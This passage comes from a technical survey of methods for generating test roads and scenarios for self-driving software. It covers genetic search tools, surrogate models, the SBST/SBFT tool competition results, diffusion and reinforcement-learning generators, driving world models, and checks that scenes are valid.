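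A program can also learn the encoding from examples. *Using a Variational Autoencoder to Learn Valid Search Spaces* (2023) describes this method for a different problem, scheduling delivery robots. One neural network compresses each example into a few numbers, and a second reconstructs the example from them. The genetic algorithm then changes the compressed numbers, whose possible values make up the latent space, and the second network turns them back into a full solution. If the examples are valid roads, most changes should produce something close to a valid road. But the search will have difficulty finding roads unlike any of the examples, and these may be the ones a tester most needs.

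### Searching for different failures

A search that rewards only failure tends to settle on one kind of failing road. AmbieGen, described in *AmbieGen tool at the SBST 2022 Tool Competition* (Humeniuk, Antoniol and Khomh, 2022), therefore has two objectives. It tries to maximise both the car's distance from the lane centre and the road's difference from a reference road, such as the highest-scoring one so far.

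AmbieGen does not add the two scores together. It ranks roads by dominance, where one road dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on one. Suppose three roads have these scores:

- Road P: 1.8 metres from the lane centre, difference 0.2
- Road Q: 1.5 metres, difference 0.6
- Road R: 1.4 metres, difference 0.5

Q dominates R, but neither P nor Q dominates the other, so the search ranks both P and Q above R. With a single objective, it would rank Q below P and might drop Q after a few generations.

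A search can also leave failure out of its score. Fierbeck (2019), in *Comparing novelty search and multi-objective search for testing self-driving car software*, built two such searches on AsFault and used them to test DeepDriving. Novelty search rewarded roads that differed from the others in the set. The second search rewarded variety within a single road, measured by its bends and the speeds they allow. This second search produced more effective tests, although both exposed failures on similar kinds of segment. A varied road may be harder because the car has to keep changing its speed and steering, whereas a road that differs from the others can still be easy.

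DeepHyperion, by Zohdinasab and colleagues, keeps a grid instead of an ordinary population. Each cell stands for a combination of features, such as a number of bends and a range of steering angles, and holds only the road on which the car came closest to failing. The program mutates a stored road, simulates the result and works out which cell it belongs to. The new road takes the cell if it is empty or if the road already there has a lower score. A gentle road with a score of 0.9 metres can stay in the grid alongside a winding one with a score of 1.9 because they are in different cells. The resulting set shows which combinations of features lead to failure, but the tester has to choose the features in advance.

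Combinatorial sampling can spread the tests out before a search begins, as CRAG does with road shapes. *ComOpT* (2021) applies the same idea to whole driving scenes. It first covers combinations of categories such as weather, type of road and manoeuvre, then optimises the exact numbers within them. The first stage keeps the search from spending all its time on one type of road, the way AsFault's search did with sharp turns.

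### Predicting a failure before simulating it

Since simulation takes most of the time, several tools use a surrogate model, a faster substitute that estimates how a drive would end. During the search, AmbieGen replaces the simulator with a simple steering controller and a few equations that model the car as having two wheels. Each search evaluates 7,500 roads, 100 in each of 75 generations. The tools in the 2021 competition simulated at most about 150 roads in two hours, so 7,500 full simulations would take around 100 hours at that rate.

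AmbieGen finds roads that are hard for the simple car. This car has a different controller from the driving system under test, so the method relies on the two having similar weaknesses. In the 2022 competition, BeamNG.AI failed on about 90 of AmbieGen's 495 valid roads, or 18 per cent. The simple car is therefore useful for finding sharp combinations of bends, but its equations do not model a camera, so they cannot predict failures caused by a neural network misreading an image.

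Other surrogates learn from earlier simulations. WOGAN trains one neural network to propose roads and another to estimate their fitness, so it can discard unpromising roads without simulating them. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) treats a road as a sequence and trains a network to label it safe or unsafe before the car drives on it.

Even a mediocre surrogate can save a lot of time. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 candidate roads would cause a failure, and that the surrogate flags 52 per cent of these and wrongly flags 4 per cent of the rest. It flags 52 + 36 = 88 roads, so the tester finds 52 failures in 88 simulations, compared with about nine if the 88 roads were chosen at random. The surrogate misses the other 48 failures, which probably include a disproportionate share of unfamiliar ones because it was trained on known failures.

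### The tool competitions

From 2021, researchers compared many of these tools in an annual competition. The tasks were simple, each with one flat two-lane road surrounded by grass, on a sunny day with no other traffic. The roads had to fit on a map 200 metres square.

Five entries tested BeamNG.AI in 2021. Frenetic and one version of the Bézier tool found at least ten times as many failures as the other three, and Frenetic's were the most varied. Deeper also used a genetic algorithm but averaged fewer than two failures in the two-hour test, about as few as Swat, which produced random roads without search. A genetic algorithm is evidently not enough by itself, and the encoding and operators matter at least as much.

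The 2022 competition added Dave-2, a neural network that steers from camera images. The organisers trained it on drives by BeamNG.AI. The table shows the average number of roads each tool generated for BeamNG.AI and the tool's final score for each driving system.

| Tool | Valid roads | Invalid roads | Score, BeamNG.AI | Score, Dave-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbieGen | 494.8 | 17.2 | 0.544 | 0.333 |
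| WOGAN | 1,146.1 | 1,453.5 | 0.514 | 0.262 |
| FreneticV | 483.6 | 0.9 | 0.447 | 0.302 |
| GenRL | 350.0 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.211 |
| EvoMBT | 27.0 | 0 | 0.216 | 0.200 |
| AdaFrenetic | 125.6 | 583.7 | 0.183 | 0.044 |

The variety of failures made up 60 per cent of the score, and generation speed and the share of valid roads made up 20 per cent each. This formula produced an odd result at the bottom of the Dave-2 ranking, where EvoMBT scored zero for variety but still finished well ahead of AdaFrenetic, which scored a little, because all of EvoMBT's roads were valid. AmbieGen's win does not depend on the formula, since it also scored highest for variety with both driving systems. WOGAN caused the most failures in BeamNG.AI, but many of them were similar.

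AmbieGen found about 90 failures in BeamNG.AI and 15 in Dave-2, but these counts do not show that Dave-2 drives better. Dave-2's top speed was 35 kilometres per hour, compared with 70 for BeamNG.AI, and halving the speed in a bend cuts the sideways acceleration to a quarter. The organisers also used different failure tolerances for the two systems.

*SBFT Tool Competition 2023 Cyber Physical Systems Track* (2023) reports on the third competition, which again judged tools by the failures they exposed and the variety of those failures.

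### Is distance from the lane centre a good score?

AsFault, Frenetic, Deeper and AmbieGen all give a road a higher score the further the car strays from the lane centre. Blattner, Kehrer and colleagues (2024) object in *Diversity-guided Search Exploration for Self-driving Cars Test Generation through Frenet Space Encoding* that good drivers move towards the outside before a bend, because a wider line reduces the sideways force. A road can therefore score highly even when the car drives it correctly.

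BeamNG.AI, for example, plans an ideal line and uses more of the road when its aggression setting is higher, which can make the score misleading. A misleading score makes the search less efficient because the program breeds from the wrong roads, but the failures it finds are still valid, since the oracle records one only if the car leaves its lane.

Blattner and colleagues' alternative, Frenilla, scores roads by the predicted chance of a failure. They marked where the car had left its lane in earlier simulations and trained a transformer, a type of neural network, on 12,561 stretches of road, each 50 metres long. The network estimates the chance of a lane departure at each point from the road's curvature, and the sum of these estimates is the road's fitness. In each generation, a genetic algorithm selects the 3,000 roads with the highest fitness, then keeps the 2,000 of these that differ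 most from the rest. It also excludes near-duplicates.

On held-out data, the network identified 52 per cent of the points where the car left its lane and 96 per cent of those where it did not. About 64 per cent of the generated roads caused a failure in BeamNG.AI. Samples that filled two hours of simulation produced 509 failures, which Blattner and colleagues compare with 20 to 25 for Frenetic in the 2021 competition.

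That comparison is unfair to Frenetic, which Blattner and colleagues did not run themselves. The competition counted a failure only if more than 85 per cent of the car was outside the lane, while they used a much stricter limit, which their paper gives as 15 per cent in one place and 30 in another. Their two hours covered only simulation, whereas Frenetic's also included generating the roads. They also say that only about half of Frenetic's roads are valid, although the figure in the 2021 competition was 74 per cent.

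Frenilla's roads were also not very new. The average distance between a generated road and the most similar training road was 0.15, below the 0.2 threshold that Frenilla uses to identify duplicates. Only about 300 of the 1,174 roads were farther than 0.2 from every training road. The experiment mostly shows that a network can produce variations on known failures. Nobody ran the same search with both scores, so it does not show that predicted failure works better than distance.

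### Why a search cannot give a failure rate

A search targets difficult roads, so the share of its tests that fail is a poor estimate of how often the driving system would fail on other roads. The effect was large in the two-hour test of the 2021 competition, where BeamNG.AI failed on roughly 1 per cent of Swat's valid roads and on 15 to 19 per cent of Frenetic's, with the same speed limit and rule for failures.

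A tester who needs a failure rate has to draw roads from a stated distribution, as Scenic does, and count the failures. The search can still reveal that a fault exists, and the two methods can be combined. For example, the search might show that the car fails when a sharp left turn follows a long straight, and the tester can then measure how common that combination is on real roads.

A search that finds no failures is also weak evidence of safety. The Bézier tool found none in some runs, but dozens in others with the same driver and settings.

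### From empty roads to a full driving stack

Most of these results come from simple driving systems. BeamNG.AI has perfect knowledge of the road, and Dave-2 turns images into steering commands without planning a route or reacting to traffic. *Boundary State Generation for Testing and Improvement of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023) cites a survey of 181 papers on testing driving systems, most of them about neural networks that drive from camera images. *The Role of Road Features and Vehicle Dynamics* (2026) still studies a simple system, the lane-keeping system supplied with BeamNG's simulator.

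Researchers test simple lane keepers in large part because they are convenient. Müller found it extremely difficult to connect driving software from a real vehicle to the simulator, because developers rarely write such software to run anywhere else. But faults in a simple lane keeper may not occur in a complete driving stack, which combines perception, prediction, planning and control. A complete stack also has many faults that tests on an empty road cannot reveal.

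Some researchers have searched for failures in complete driving stacks, usually by varying the traffic instead of the road. According to *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022), ComOpT found numerous failures in Apollo. scenoRITA, by Almanee, Wu and colleagues (2021), also tests Apollo. It encodes a scenario as a list of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians on an existing map, each with its own path, speed and size. Crossover swaps road users between scenarios, and mutation can add them, remove them or change any of their properties. The oracles check for collisions and other safety violations, and for braking and acceleration hard enough to make passengers uncomfortable. The program then groups similar violations so that testers don't have to read duplicate reports.

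scenoRITA found nearly a quarter more violations than random generation, a smaller gain than AsFault's on single roads. Random traffic may already cause so many problems for a full stack that a search has less to add. And since scenoRITA leaves the map as it is, its results do not show whether evolved roads would expose faults in Apollo too.

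## Generators learned from recorded roads and driving data

A learned generator takes its shapes from real roads, traffic or video, whereas the generators described so far can use only the pieces, rules and encodings that programmers gave them.

Meta-Sim, an early system from 2019, learned only part of the scene. A person wrote a grammar that decided which lanes, cars and trees a scene contained, much like the rules for streets and façades. A neural network then adjusted the positions, angles and colours of these objects until rendered images of the scenes had similar statistics to photographs taken from a real car. Meta-Sim could therefore learn how cars are usually positioned on a road, but it could not add a kind of junction that the grammar lacked. Later systems also learn the structure of the scene. Some produce only roads, some produce roads with traffic, and the newest produce camera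 images.

### Turning noise into roads

*DiffRoad* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2024) generates road layouts with a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove random noise from examples. After training, it can gradually turn pure noise into something that resembles the examples. Its dataset contains about 247,000 roads from OpenStreetMap, at intersections, roundabouts, flyovers, and pick-up and drop-off zones in Singapore, the United Kingdom and Japan. Each training example consists of the twelve roads nearest the centre of a site, and each road is a list of points.

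One round of training has four steps:

1. The program picks a real layout and a random step number t between 1 and 500.
2. It adds random noise to every coordinate. The higher the step number, the more noise it adds.
3. The network receives the noisy layout, the step number and the conditions, such as the type and size of the site. It estimates the noise.
4. The program compares the estimate with the noise it actually added, and adjusts the network to reduce the error.

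The second step uses this formula:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

Here x₀ is a coordinate in the real layout, ε is the noise, and ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 at the first step to almost 0 at the last. With DiffRoad's settings, the weight of x₀ is 0.78 at step 100, 0.36 at step 200 and less than 0.002 at step 500, when the layout is almost entirely noise.

Suppose a scaled coordinate is 0.50 and the program draws a noise value of −0.20 at step 100. The noisy coordinate is 0.776 × 0.50 + 0.630 × (−0.20) = 0.262. If the network estimates the noise correctly, solving the formula for x₀ gives 0.50. If it estimates −0.10, the result is 0.42 and the point is misplaced.

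An error in a point's position matters most when its neighbours don't share it. If the whole road shifts slightly to the left, it is still a good road, but if one point shifts left and the next shifts right, the road has a kink. Zhou and colleagues therefore add a second penalty for errors in the difference between neighbouring points.

To generate a layout, the program fills all twelve roads with random numbers. The network then estimates the noise, and the program removes a small part of it. This repeats until step 0. The small steps let the layout settle on one possibility. Removing all the noise at once would work badly, because an estimate made from almost pure noise amounts to an average of many possible layouts. The conditions steer the process, so a tester can, for example, ask for a site with three three-way intersections.

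The network learns only the horizontal layout of the roads. A formula adds the slopes afterwards, using each road's curvature and the limits in design regulations, such as a maximum gradient of 5 per cent at 80 kilometres per hour. The layout is a list of points without lanes, so the program that converts it to OpenDRIVE has to add the lanes and the links between them.

Before conversion, a filter scores each layout, starting at 100 and deducting points if the curvature changes at a different rate than on real roads or if roads overlap.

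| Type of site | Layouts generated | Layouts that passed | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabouts | 113,738 | 102,284 | 90% |
| Pick-up and drop-off zones | 12,564 | 10,980 | 87% |
| Intersections | 494,894 | 420,659 | 85% |
| Flyovers | 109,082 | 65,094 | 60% |

The filter may partly explain the low yield for flyovers, since a flyover's roads cross on the map by design. At 0.3 seconds per layout, the whole set takes about 62 hours to compute.

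Zhou and colleagues also loaded some of the roads into CARLA and another simulator. In one pick-up zone, the car hit the edge of the road after 11.8 seconds. They present this as proof that the scenes can test safety, but a flaw in the road might equally have caused it, because neither part of the filter's score directly checks that a car can get round every bend.

### How close DiffRoad's roads are to real ones

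To measure realism, the researchers generated 5,000 layouts each with DiffRoad and two older kinds of network: a variational autoencoder (VAE), which compresses examples and reconstructs them, and a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to produce examples that a second network classifies as real.

The first measure in the table is the Hausdorff distance, the greatest distance from any point in one layout to the nearest point in the other. The second compares the distribution of road lengths with the real distribution, and is zero if the two are identical.

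| Method | Distance, Singapore | Distance, UK | Distance, Japan | Length difference, Singapore | Length difference, UK | Length difference, Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffRoad | 134.2 | 110.8 | 98.8 | 0.0017 | 0.0007 | 0.0026 |
| VAE | 138.8 | 111.5 | 101.9 | 0.0646 | 0.0263 | 0.0205 |
| GAN | 144.7 | 114.3 | 108.1 | 0.0507 | 0.0551 | 0.0757 |

DiffRoad did best on every measure, but its distance scores were only 0.6 to 3.3 per cent better than the VAE's. Its road lengths were 8 to 38 times closer to the real distribution than the VAE's. Its roads were also smoother than those of the VAE and the GAN, although only slightly smoother than the GAN's in Singapore.

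A generator that copied its training roads would get perfect scores on these measures, but it would be useless to a tester who could import the originals. Zhou and colleagues call their roads diverse and show varied examples, but they report no separate measure of diversity. Many of the 599,000 usable layouts could therefore be near-copies of real sites or of each other.

The filter also has the side effect of changing the mix of what remains, just as a sampler does when it rejects crowded traffic scenes. In the Japanese data, it increased the difference in road lengths from 0.0015 to 0.0026.

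### Learning from a reward instead of from roads

A network can also learn from a score that a programmer defines, without any recorded roads. Two systems use this approach for places that are hard to collect data on or to vary.

*Probabilistic Generative Modeling for Procedural Roundabout Generation for Developing Countries* (Ikram, Pan and Liu, 2023) generates roundabouts, using a neural network to choose how the approach roads connect to the circle. JunctionArt's roundabout program can vary the shape of the circle, but it connects the approach roads by a fixed rule. If four lanes have to join a circle with ten possible connection points, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 arrangements. With eight lanes there are 100 million, and in many of them the connecting roads cross each other or cut through the circle.

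Ikram and colleagues used a generative flow network, or GFlowNet, which samples each arrangement with a probability proportional to its reward. An ordinary optimiser would instead look for the best arrangement and return it repeatedly. If only two arrangements exist, with rewards of 100 and 10, the GFlowNet picks the first about 91 per cent of the time. If both have a reward of 100, it picks each half the time, which produces the variety.

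Building a roundabout to check it takes 0.2 seconds, which is too slow for training. The researchers therefore replace each connecting road with a straight line and count how many simple checks the drawing passes. With four lanes there are ten checks: the six pairs of lines must not cross, and none of the four lines may cut the circle. The reward is

R = bᴰ

where D is the share of checks passed and b is a fixed number. With b = 100, an arrangement that passes all ten checks has a reward of 100, one that passes nine has 63, and one that passes five has 10.

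The network builds an arrangement by choosing one connection point at a time. Training adjusts its choices until the following holds for every possible series of choices:

Z · P(forward) = R · P(backward)

P(forward) is the probability that the network makes this series of choices, and P(backward) is the probability that a fixed random rule undoes them in reverse order. Z is a number the network learns, equal to the sum of all rewards. Once the two sides match, an arrangement with twice the reward comes up twice as often.

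Ikram and colleagues compared the GFlowNet with the older rule-based program and with a standard reinforcement learning method, which learns by trial and error to collect a high reward. With eight lanes, the rule-based program scored 30.3 for avoiding overlaps, the GFlowNet 28.1 and the standard method 25.8. The GFlowNet's roundabouts were about twice as varied as the standard method's, measured by the average distance between their connecting roads. With four lanes, the standard method scored slightly higher than the GFlowNet but produced almost the same roundabout every time.

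The GFlowNet's layouts are slightly less often valid but much more varied, which is worthwhile if a reliable check follows. Its main inconvenience is that the researchers trained it separately for each set of approach roads. It also includes no information about real roundabouts beyond the rule against overlaps.

The second system designs underground garages for testing automated parking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adverse Garage Scenario Generation*, Li (2024) chose reinforcement learning partly because there were too few garage layouts to train on. The garage is a grid of 9-metre squares with one entrance and one exit. An imaginary car moves from square to square and turns each one it visits into road, while free squares beside the road become parking bays. The network that steers the car receives rewards for more parking spaces and a good layout of roads and junctions, and penalties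 when the car hits an obstacle, turns back or creates a solid block of four road squares.

Li then used CARLA to test a camera-based driving network in 16 of the garages, 50 times each. A difficulty score, based on the lengths of the roads and the junctions, had a correlation of −0.64 with the success rate. The hardest garages account for almost all of this correlation. In the eleven with a difficulty of 0.4 or less, the car succeeded in 80 to 98 per cent of attempts, with no sign of a decline as difficulty rose. In the five above 0.6, it averaged 53 per cent. It never succeeded in one of these, because the only route had a series of tight bends near the entrance.

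The method can generate garages that nobody has recorded, but Li's rules limit them to one level with no interior walls and only right-angled roads.

### Generating roads and traffic together

If a generator produces only roads, another program must add the vehicles, and it may put them where real drivers would not be. A joint generator produces the lanes and vehicles together, so it can learn, for example, that queues form before junctions. It usually represents the scene from above, with a graph of connected lanes and a box for each road user.

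*Scenario Dreamer* (2025) criticises two kinds of earlier learned generators. Some, such as SLEDGE (2024), generate the starting scene with a diffusion model but then move the vehicles by simple rules. Others also learn the movement, but produce only short scenes in which no other road user reacts to the car under test. Testers cannot use these scenes for closed-loop tests, because if the car under test braked, a following car would drive through it.

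Many of these generators also store the scene as an image, which is wasteful. A 256-by-256 overhead image has 65,536 pixels, most of them empty. Thirty vehicles, each with x and y coordinates, heading, length, width and speed, need only 180 numbers, and the lanes perhaps a few thousand more. Scenario Dreamer applies diffusion to compressed lists of lanes and bounding boxes instead of pixels. A second network, trained on recorded traffic, then moves the vehicles in response to one another.

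To evaluate it, its developers compared the generated scenes statistically with real ones. They also ran driving networks, trained by reinforcement learning, in the generated scenes, and the networks had more trouble there than in a conventional simulator. That is encouraging, but difficulty alone is ambiguous, because a network may fail either because the traffic is realistically demanding or because a generated lane has a break in it.

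### From a crash report to a scenario file

Recordings of ordinary traffic contain few crashes, but authorities keep written reports of them. In *Txt2Sce*, Ji, Feng and colleagues (2025) use a language model to turn such reports into OpenSCENARIO files. They began with 387 reports about autonomous vehicles from the California Department of Motor Vehicles. They removed the rear-end collisions, which left 180, and then merged similar cases and dropped the simplest until 33 remained.

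The conversion divides the work between the language model and ordinary software:

1. The language model answers a series of questions about the report: how many other road users there were, what type they were, where they were and what they did. It has to express positions in seven standard categories relative to the autonomous vehicle, and behaviour as a sequence of 13 standard actions, such as turning or slowing down.
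2. A program searches a lane-level map for places that fit the answers and picks one at random. It then assigns the vehicles to lanes, so that a car due to turn left starts in a lane from which it can.
3. The program fills in the parts of the file that depend on the map, and the language model writes the rest, including speeds, paths and the order of events.

The resulting scenario only approximates the crash. It takes place on a similar road, and if the report doesn't give the speed or weather, the defaults are 6 metres per second for a car, 3 for a bicycle, and sunshine.

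Three of the researchers checked the language model's answers by hand. The model correctly identified the number of other road users in 96.9 per cent of cases, their types in 97.6 per cent, their actions in 90.2 per cent and their positions in 87.8 per cent. It did worse on actions and positions because reports often leave them implicit. If the errors were independent, all four answers would be right about 75 per cent of the time.

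Ji and colleagues corrected these errors before running the files, so the following results include human help. All 33 files ran in CARLA, and 31 matched the reports. In the other two, vehicles acted at the wrong moment. Such an error is easy to overlook and can ruin a test, because a car that pulls out two seconds late may pass safely behind the vehicle it was supposed to endanger. *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* describes another typical error, a scenario that makes sense as text but contains movements no real vehicle could perform.

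Txt2Sce then varies each scenario by adding one element at a time, such as weather, another vehicle or an obstacle, in several versions. With two versions of each of five elements, this gives 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 scenarios. Each new scenario differs from the one before it by a single addition, so if the driving system fails only in the new one, the tester knows to examine that addition. The 33 original scenarios produced 4,373 files, and the researchers kept 1,832 after removing similar ones.

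They used these to test Autoware, an open-source driving system, and counted 1,788 cases of unexpected behaviour. The count is less impressive than it looks, because 1,143 of the cases concern uncomfortable driving, which was judged by strict limits. For example, any turn faster than 10 degrees per second counted, but a car rounding a bend with a 15-metre radius at a modest 5 metres per second turns at 19 degrees per second (5/15 = 0.33 radians per second).

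The 179 collisions are more informative. Scenarios with two other vehicles accounted for 62.5 per cent of them, although there were only about half as many of these scenarios as scenarios with one. A collision was therefore roughly three times as likely with two other vehicles as with one. Ji and colleagues also traced some of the failures to specific defects in Autoware's code, which is better evidence that the tests are useful than any count.

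### World models that generate the camera view

The methods above all produce explicit geometry, a list of lanes and vehicles with their coordinates, from which a separate program draws the images. A driving world model generates the images directly. It is a neural network, trained on driving video, that predicts the next camera images from the latest ones and the car's next movement.

The main attraction of learned generators is realism. They learn glare, spray and worn road markings from real video, so no artist has to model them. In 2025 Wayve, a British developer of driving systems, published a model that generates up to five camera views at once. According to its *GAIA 2 Technical Report* (2025), a user can set the car's speed and steering, the country, the weather, the time of day, and details such as the number of lanes and whether there are crossings.

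Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive environments. Waymo's model produces both camera images and the output of lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. In one of the company's examples, the simulation follows a real encounter with a wrong-way vehicle, then switches to generated images so that the driving system can try a different response. Bloomberg's *Waymo Says Genie 3 Simulations Can Help Boost Robotaxi Rollout* (2026) reports that Waymo wants to train its software on rare situations this way and expects the model to help it expand into more markets. Both sources describe what the company intends, and neither gives testers a way to judge how accurate the simulations are.

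World models handle the other vehicles in different ways, and this decides much of what a tester can do with them:

| Arrangement | What moves the other vehicles | Can they react? | Where their positions are stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional 3D simulator | Rules or scripts | Yes, if the rules provide for it | In the simulator |
| Video drawn over a recorded layout | The recording | No | In the recording |
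| Video drawn over a simulated layout | A traffic simulator | Yes, if its rules provide for it | In the traffic simulator |
| Video with traffic predicted by the network | The network | Often | Only in the generated images |

*BirdDreams*, which researchers at Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST published in November 2026, belongs in the last row. Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026) explain that a network that learns only from camera video has trouble with traffic, because vehicles hide one another and the same movement in the image can mean different speeds at different distances. Their network therefore generates two videos at once, the camera view and a simple overhead diagram of the roads and vehicles, and each influences the other. The diagram covers a square about 69 metres wide with 480 pixels per side, so one pixel always represents 14 centimetres.

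The diagram also helps the network follow the steering. The program shifts the latest diagram down by 14 pixels if the car moves forward 2 metres, and rotates it if the car turns. The network receives the scene as it would look if only the car had moved, then adds the movements of other road users.

Seo and colleagues made the car depart from its recorded route to test whether other vehicles would react. In their examples, a following vehicle slows down after the car cuts in, and a crossing vehicle stops when the car fails to yield. They also had 25 people compare pairs of videos, one by BirdDreams and one by a similar network without the diagram. Both networks received a map of the roads. Across 375 comparisons, participants judged BirdDreams's traffic more realistic in 57 per cent and the other network's in 24 per cent.

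The participants also marked what was wrong with the video they liked less:

| Fault | BirdDreams | Network without the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible motion, such as vanishing or sliding | 9% | 27% |
| Unnatural driving | 6% | 24% |
| No suitable reaction to others | 11% | 19% |

The improvement is clear, but these figures understate the faults of both networks because nobody marked faults in the preferred video. For BirdDreams, the most common fault was a missing reaction, which is also the fault most likely to lead to a crash caused solely by the simulator.

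### Measuring, editing and repeating a generated drive

With explicit geometry, an oracle can use stored coordinates to calculate how much of the car is outside its lane. With a video model, the car's position first has to be estimated from the images, which Seo and colleagues did with another neural network. When they gave BirdDreams a recorded route to follow, the car in the generated video was on average 3.8 metres from its intended position on one set of test drives and 3.4 metres on another. The best competing versions had average errors of 5.9 and 3.8 metres, respectively.

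An error of 3.8 metres is wider than a typical lane, but the car may still have been in the correct lane, because delay also counts as error. At 15 metres per second, a car that is a quarter of a second late is 3.75 metres behind. Some of the error may also come from the network that estimated the positions. Still, with errors this large, an out-of-bounds limit of 10 per cent of a car's width would be meaningless.

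Tools for editing generated scenes have improved. In BirdDreams, a user can add or rotate a vehicle in the first overhead diagram, and the network draws a matching camera image. The network then generates the vehicle's movements. A tester who needs the vehicle to brake hard after exactly three seconds can supply the whole overhead video instead, but the vehicle then follows a fixed path and no longer reacts. A conventional simulator can combine scripted and reactive behaviour.

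Repeating a test is the hardest part. Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams the same first image, map and route for the car, and changed only the random seed. The car collided with another vehicle in one video but not in the other. Each scenario therefore has an unknown probability of ending in a crash. If the car crashes in 7 of 20 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the crash rate is about 15 to 59 per cent. If it crashes in only 3 of 20 after a repair, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Keeping the same seed does not solve this, because the repaired software steers differently and the network receives different input from then on.

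One way to regain control is to simulate the traffic separately and use the network only to generate the images. The engineering company Bosch does this in a system that produces seven camera views. A 3D simulator moves the vehicles and projects the lanes and bounding boxes into each camera's view, and the network generates realistic images over them. In *BoschDreams-7V*, Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue that a network that has to generate both the traffic and the images tends to produce vanishing vehicles, distorted lanes and inconsistent camera views.

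The simulator can check for collisions exactly, and a tester can script the traffic. The images remained stable for more than 209 seconds but did not match the simulated state perfectly. At the fastest setting, which delivers about 11 images per second from each camera, the car's apparent route was 7.0 metres off on average. A slower setting with sharper images reduced this to 4.9 metres. If the images show a car several metres from its box in the simulator, the driving system brakes for the car's position in the images, while the oracle measures the distance to the box.

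### Common scenes and missing cases

A learned generator reproduces patterns in its training data, including some that are easy to miss. DiffRoad learned from roads in Singapore, the United Kingdom and Japan, where traffic drives on the left, but Zhou and colleagues ran their CARLA tests with traffic on the right. This makes little difference at a symmetrical crossroads, but slip roads and the approaches to a roundabout may bend the wrong way. A tester in Germany who noticed the problem could mirror the layouts.

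The rarity of dangerous scenarios in driving data is harder to correct. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupled Diffusion Sparks Adaptive Scene Generation*, point out that learned models struggle to produce difficult scenarios because public datasets consist largely of safe, ordinary driving. Even a model that matched the data perfectly would generate dangerous scenarios only as often as they occur there, and an imperfect one may treat them as noise and never generate them.

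Conditioning a generator can raise the share of rare cases, but only for labelled features. A tester can use DiffRoad to generate only roundabouts, for example, but generating roundabouts with confusing exits would require a label for confusing exits. Searching the model's latent space can find difficult scenes without labels, although this also works best near the training examples. Txt2Sce avoids the problem by starting from crash reports, but its selection is also biased, because the rear-end collisions it leaves out made up more than half of the reports.

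Learned generators also produce valid roads less reliably than rule-based ones. PGDrive and RoadGen assemble pieces that already contain correct lanes, so they mainly need to check for overlaps. DiffRoad discarded 18 per cent of its layouts, and its filter detects only two kinds of mistake. *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Song, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 91 studies and found similar complaints across the field: poor outputs, weak performance on cases that are underrepresented in the training data, trouble with specialised tasks and high computing requirements.

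For camera-based systems, the gain in realism can be worth these disadvantages, because a fault triggered by glare on a wet road may never appear in a conventional simulator. The gain is harder to justify for software that only plans a path. A learned generator is the wrong tool for recreating the boulder in Yosemite Valley, whichever kind of software is being tested, because hardly any training video will show a rock where a one-way road divides. A script for a conventional simulator can put one there with a single pair of coordinates.

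## Checking that a scene is valid and a failure is real

Search-based generators need validity checks more than other generators do, because they create new roads from the highest-scoring ones, and a road that no car can follow scores very well. Testers check that the scene is valid before the drive, and after a failure they check whether a competent driver could have avoided it.

### Checks before the drive

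The checks run from the cheapest to the most expensive:

1. The road does not cross itself, has no bend that is too tight and lies inside the map.
2. Every lane that should continue leads into another lane, and their ends meet.
3. The car can reach its destination by following these connections.
4. Every vehicle starts in a lane it may use, faces the right way and touches nothing.
5. The simulator loads the scene correctly.

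The test for crossings has to use the full width of the road. If two stretches of a 7-metre road run side by side with their centre lines 5 metres apart, the lines never cross, but the asphalt overlaps by 2 metres. To find tight bends, a program can compute the radius of the circle through three neighbouring points:

R = abc / 4A

Here a, b and c are the side lengths of the triangle formed by the three points, and A is its area. For points at (0, 0), (10, 1) and (20, 0), in metres, the radius is 50.5 metres.

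A map can have correct lane connections and still have no route to the destination, for example if the only road there is one-way in the wrong direction. Starting positions can also be unfair even when no objects overlap. A car that starts at 15 metres per second, 10 metres behind a stationary lorry, needs about 14 metres to stop even if it brakes hard.

Loading errors are easy to miss because the simulator may run anyway. Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025) report in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* that MetaDrive did not set up its environment properly when they ran several scenarios in a row, so they had to reset it before each one.

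Tests on a single empty road mostly need the geometric checks. In *Machine Learning Testing in an ADAS Case Study*, Moghadam, Borg and colleagues (2022) describe how a later version of Deeper applies them. Deeper rejects a road that leaves the map, crosses itself, starts and ends at the same point, or turns so sharply that the car has to enter the opposite lane. It does not count rejected roads as failures. If crossover produces an invalid road, Deeper cuts the parents at another point, and if five attempts fail, it keeps the parents.

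These limits also affect the search. Moghadam and colleagues found that the valid roads were so alike that crossover mostly produced invalid roads or near-copies of the parents. They therefore relied more on mutation.

Invalid roads need not be a large problem for such simple tests. *SBFT Tool Competition 2024* (Biagiola and Klikovits, 2024) reports that 96 to nearly 100 per cent of each tool's roads were valid, whereas more than half of WOGAN's roads in 2022 were invalid. Valid road networks are harder to generate, as JunctionArt's low yield on large maps shows. The competition checked only the roads' geometry.

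### When a bend is too tight for the speed

A car in a bend needs a sideways acceleration equal to its speed squared divided by the bend's radius. At 70 kilometres per hour, or 19.44 metres per second, a 30-metre bend requires 19.44²/30 = 12.6 metres per second squared. Ordinary tyres on dry asphalt can provide roughly 8 to 10 metres per second squared. If the test holds the car at that speed, the car will leave the lane whatever the software does, so the failure is little evidence of a software fault.

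If lateral acceleration is limited to 8 metres per second squared, the tightest possible bend has a radius of about 47 metres at 70 kilometres per hour and 6 metres at 25 kilometres per hour. A single limit on curvature is therefore too loose for a fast car or too strict for a slow one.

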